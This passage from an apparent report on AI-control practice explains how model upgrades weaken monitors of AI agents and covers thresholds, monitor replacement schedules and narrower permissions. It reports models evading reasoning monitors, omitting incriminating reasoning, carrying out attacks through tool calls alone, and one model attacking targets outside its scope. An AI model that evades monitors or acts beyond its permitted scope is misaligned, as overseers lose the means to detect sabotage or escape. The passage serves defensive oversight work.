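An upgrade can also remove evidence the monitor relied on. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The decline appeared across most output lengths, according to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*. Financial Express reports that some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, only tool calls.

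The next version continued the trend. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests, although monitors that also had access to the model's actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

When an agent's reasoning becomes less readable, a drop in alarms could mean that the agent is behaving better or that it is revealing less. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI attributes this to better alignment, and its other alignment tests support that explanation. A small developer whose alarms halve after an upgrade may have no other tests. Only fresh planted runs can show whether its monitor still catches what it should.

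In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers looked for the causes using two indirect measures: how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, and how well it can alter its reasoning when told to. Models could do more without written reasoning when pretraining had made them better at predicting text, and after some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over their written reasoning. The researchers expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. However, according to Inc. Russia, the models with more control were no better at getting past monitors in some tests.

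The result on reinforcement learning differs from a finding earlier in the year. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study by OpenAI and several universities in which reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their reasoning by more than a factor of ten. Both findings may be correct for the training methods that each group studied. A developer's evidence about how one generation of models reasons may therefore not hold for the next.

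A monitor could suddenly lose value if the architecture of the models it monitors changes. OpenAI recently changed its models so that they can think for longer before producing each token of reasoning, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, and this may leave less of the thinking in the text. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that monitoring could quickly become much harder if models do more of their thinking in hidden internal loops, or if agents exchange internal signals instead of text.

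The length of the visible reasoning is a poor guide to whether this has happened. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examines two models that repeat the same internal calculations several times before writing each token. When the number of repetitions rose from four to eight, changes in how well a monitor could read the models were not significantly related to changes in the length of their reasoning. After an upgrade, a developer therefore has to measure the monitor's catch rate again, with and without the reasoning, even if the new traces are as long as the old ones.

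Developers who train their agents can reverse some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes experiments that deliberately made models' reasoning less informative, for example by compressing it or by training the models against a monitor. Further training that concentrated on the least informative traces substantially restored what a monitor could learn from them. Renters cannot do this, but they also have less to lose, since they see at most a summary of their agents' reasoning.

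### A threshold that no longer fits

A monitor can distinguish bad runs from innocent ones as well as before and still fail because the scores have shifted. Suppose the example company set a threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, and its monitor catches 56% of bad runs at that threshold, as in the earlier bell-curve example. After an upgrade, the scores of all runs rise by half a standard deviation. The false-alarm rate rises to 3.4%, so about 340 innocent runs a month enter a queue meant for 100.

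A fall in scores is more dangerous than a rise because it looks like an improvement. If all scores drop by half a standard deviation, only about 23 innocent runs a month exceed the threshold, but the catch rate falls from 56% to 37%.

Ranking the runs and sending the top 100 to the employee avoids both problems, but it does not help when only some scores shift. If long runs score higher merely for being long, harmless long runs will fill the top 100. The company could then group runs by length, rank each group separately, and send the employee the top few from each.

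Longer runs also cause more false alarms when a monitor checks them in sections. If the monitor wrongly flags a section with probability f, and its errors are independent, then for a run of n sections

false-alarm rate per run = 1 − (1 − f)^n

With f at 0.1%, a run of 10 sections has a false-alarm rate of about 1%, and a run of 20 has about 2%. Doubling the length of every run would therefore double the queue, even if the monitor and the agent's honesty stayed the same. The company can reset the threshold quickly, since it collects the 600 runs it needs from a new agent in about two days.

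### When the supplier changes or retires the model

A rented monitor may change while its name stays the same. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI notes that the comparison scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the scores published at launch. Some providers sell dated versions that they promise not to change, and developers who rent a monitor should choose one where they can.

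The company can also check for changes itself by keeping 50 old transcripts and having the monitor score them again each week. That takes 10 million tokens, which costs $20 at $2 per million. Scores vary a little between attempts, but if the average clearly shifts, the company should repeat its planted tests before relying on the monitor again.

Developers will notice when a provider retires a model, because requests to it stop working. Retirement is a particular problem for trusted monitoring, which relies on the old, weak models that providers have the least reason to keep selling. The replacement they recommend will usually be stronger, and may be too capable to count as trusted.

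A downloaded monitor can outlast every rented one because nobody can withdraw it, but it receives no improvements. On OpenAI's test of malicious instructions hidden in outside content, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, so the share that succeeded fell about eighteenfold. A frozen monitor keeps whatever weaknesses it had, and attackers can keep collecting prompts that work against it. OpenAI expected its older models to do worse on one set of attacks because attackers had designed those prompts to defeat earlier models.

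### Replacing the monitor on a schedule

Replacing the monitor regularly limits the gap. Suppose each new monitor has the ability that agents had L months earlier, and the developer uses it for k months. The horizon ratio then starts at 2^(L/d) and rises to 2^((L+k)/d) just before the next replacement.

An L of 4 is a reasonable starting point for a developer who rents a frontier agent and monitors it with the newest open-weight model, since Epoch AI measured an average lag of about four months. Trust tests add to L because agents keep improving while the developer tests the monitor. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took three months, and tests of that length would raise L to 7.

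| Lag at the start (L) | Time in use (k) | Ratio if d is 4 months | Ratio if d is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | 2 to 5.7 | 1.5 to 2.7 |
| 7 months | 6 months | 3.4 to 9.5 | 2 to 3.6 |
| 4 months | 12 months | 2 to 16 | 1.5 to 4.9 |

If R is the largest acceptable ratio, the longest time a developer can keep a monitor is

k = d × log₂(R) − L

With R at 8, d at 4 and L at 4, this comes to eight months. Three months of testing reduce it to five. The developer would then need to start testing the next monitor about two months after installing the current one. Few small teams could keep this up alone, which is another argument for the certified list of monitors described earlier. A certifier that tests new models as they come out could do most of the testing once for all developers.

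### When no trusted monitor is strong enough

A replacement schedule works only while each new monitor can be stronger than the last. Once the developer's monitor reaches the trust limit T, L grows by a month every month. No suitable monitor exists after the agent's horizon passes R × T.

An agent that now has horizon A and doubles it every d months reaches that point after

time left = d × log₂(R × T / A)

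The university group has a two-hour agent. If the trust limit is half an hour and R is 8, its monitor loses its value when the group's agents reach four hours, which is one doubling away, or four to seven months. If the trust limit is two hours, that happens at 16 hours, which is three doublings away, or 12 to 21 months. The group has more time if its agents improve more slowly than the frontier.

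A developer that rents a frontier agent has no such interval. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours is already at the edge of the more generous limit and four times the cautious one. Developers that fine-tune the best open-weight models reach the same limits a few months later. By late 2026 they have probably passed the cautious limit and may have passed the generous one.

Neither R nor T is known, and the values of 8 and half an hour are only working assumptions. Errors in them have a limited effect. If the true value of R or T is twice the estimate, the developer gains only one doubling time, or four to seven months. For the same reason, better instructions for an old monitor, or better evidence that it is trustworthy, can extend its useful life only a little unless the gain is large.

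### Working without known limits

A developer can roughly estimate R for its own work by running several monitors with different time horizons over the same planted runs and seeing where the catch rate becomes too low. The estimate would probably be optimistic, because an agent that tries to hide its actions may do so better than the people who wrote the planted runs. There is no comparable test for T, so the developer needs a plan in case its trusted monitor is already too weak.

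Running a weaker agent is the most direct remedy. Halving the agent's time horizon halves the ratio, and the company could reserve its strongest agent for the tasks that need it. A weaker agent may also be easier to monitor for developers who can read its reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor, and Inc. Russia describes OpenAI research in which a smaller model with long reasoning sometimes matched a stronger one with shorter reasoning. The smaller model needed more computing power for the same result, which raises the developer's costs.

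Narrower permissions limit the harm from runs that the monitor misses. If the company's catch rate fell from 56% to 26%, it would miss 74% of bad runs instead of 44%, or 1.7 times as many. Halving the damage that one run can do would more than offset that increase. The company could have the agent work on a copy of the code, without customer records or the ability to publish anything. Clearer instructions also help. When AISI told Astra that anything not specifically listed was out of scope, its attacks on outside targets fell substantially, Financial Express reports. But withholding a password also stops an agent that ignores its instructions.

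The remaining option is to use a stronger monitor that the developer trusts because of its behaviour in tests rather than its weakness. It will probably catch more, but the developer has less assurance that it will report everything it detects. Keeping the old monitor alongside it costs little and provides a partial check, since the old model can still catch crude misbehaviour that the newer one might detect but not report. A company that rents a frontier agent should narrow the agent's permissions first, because this limits the damage even if both monitors fail.
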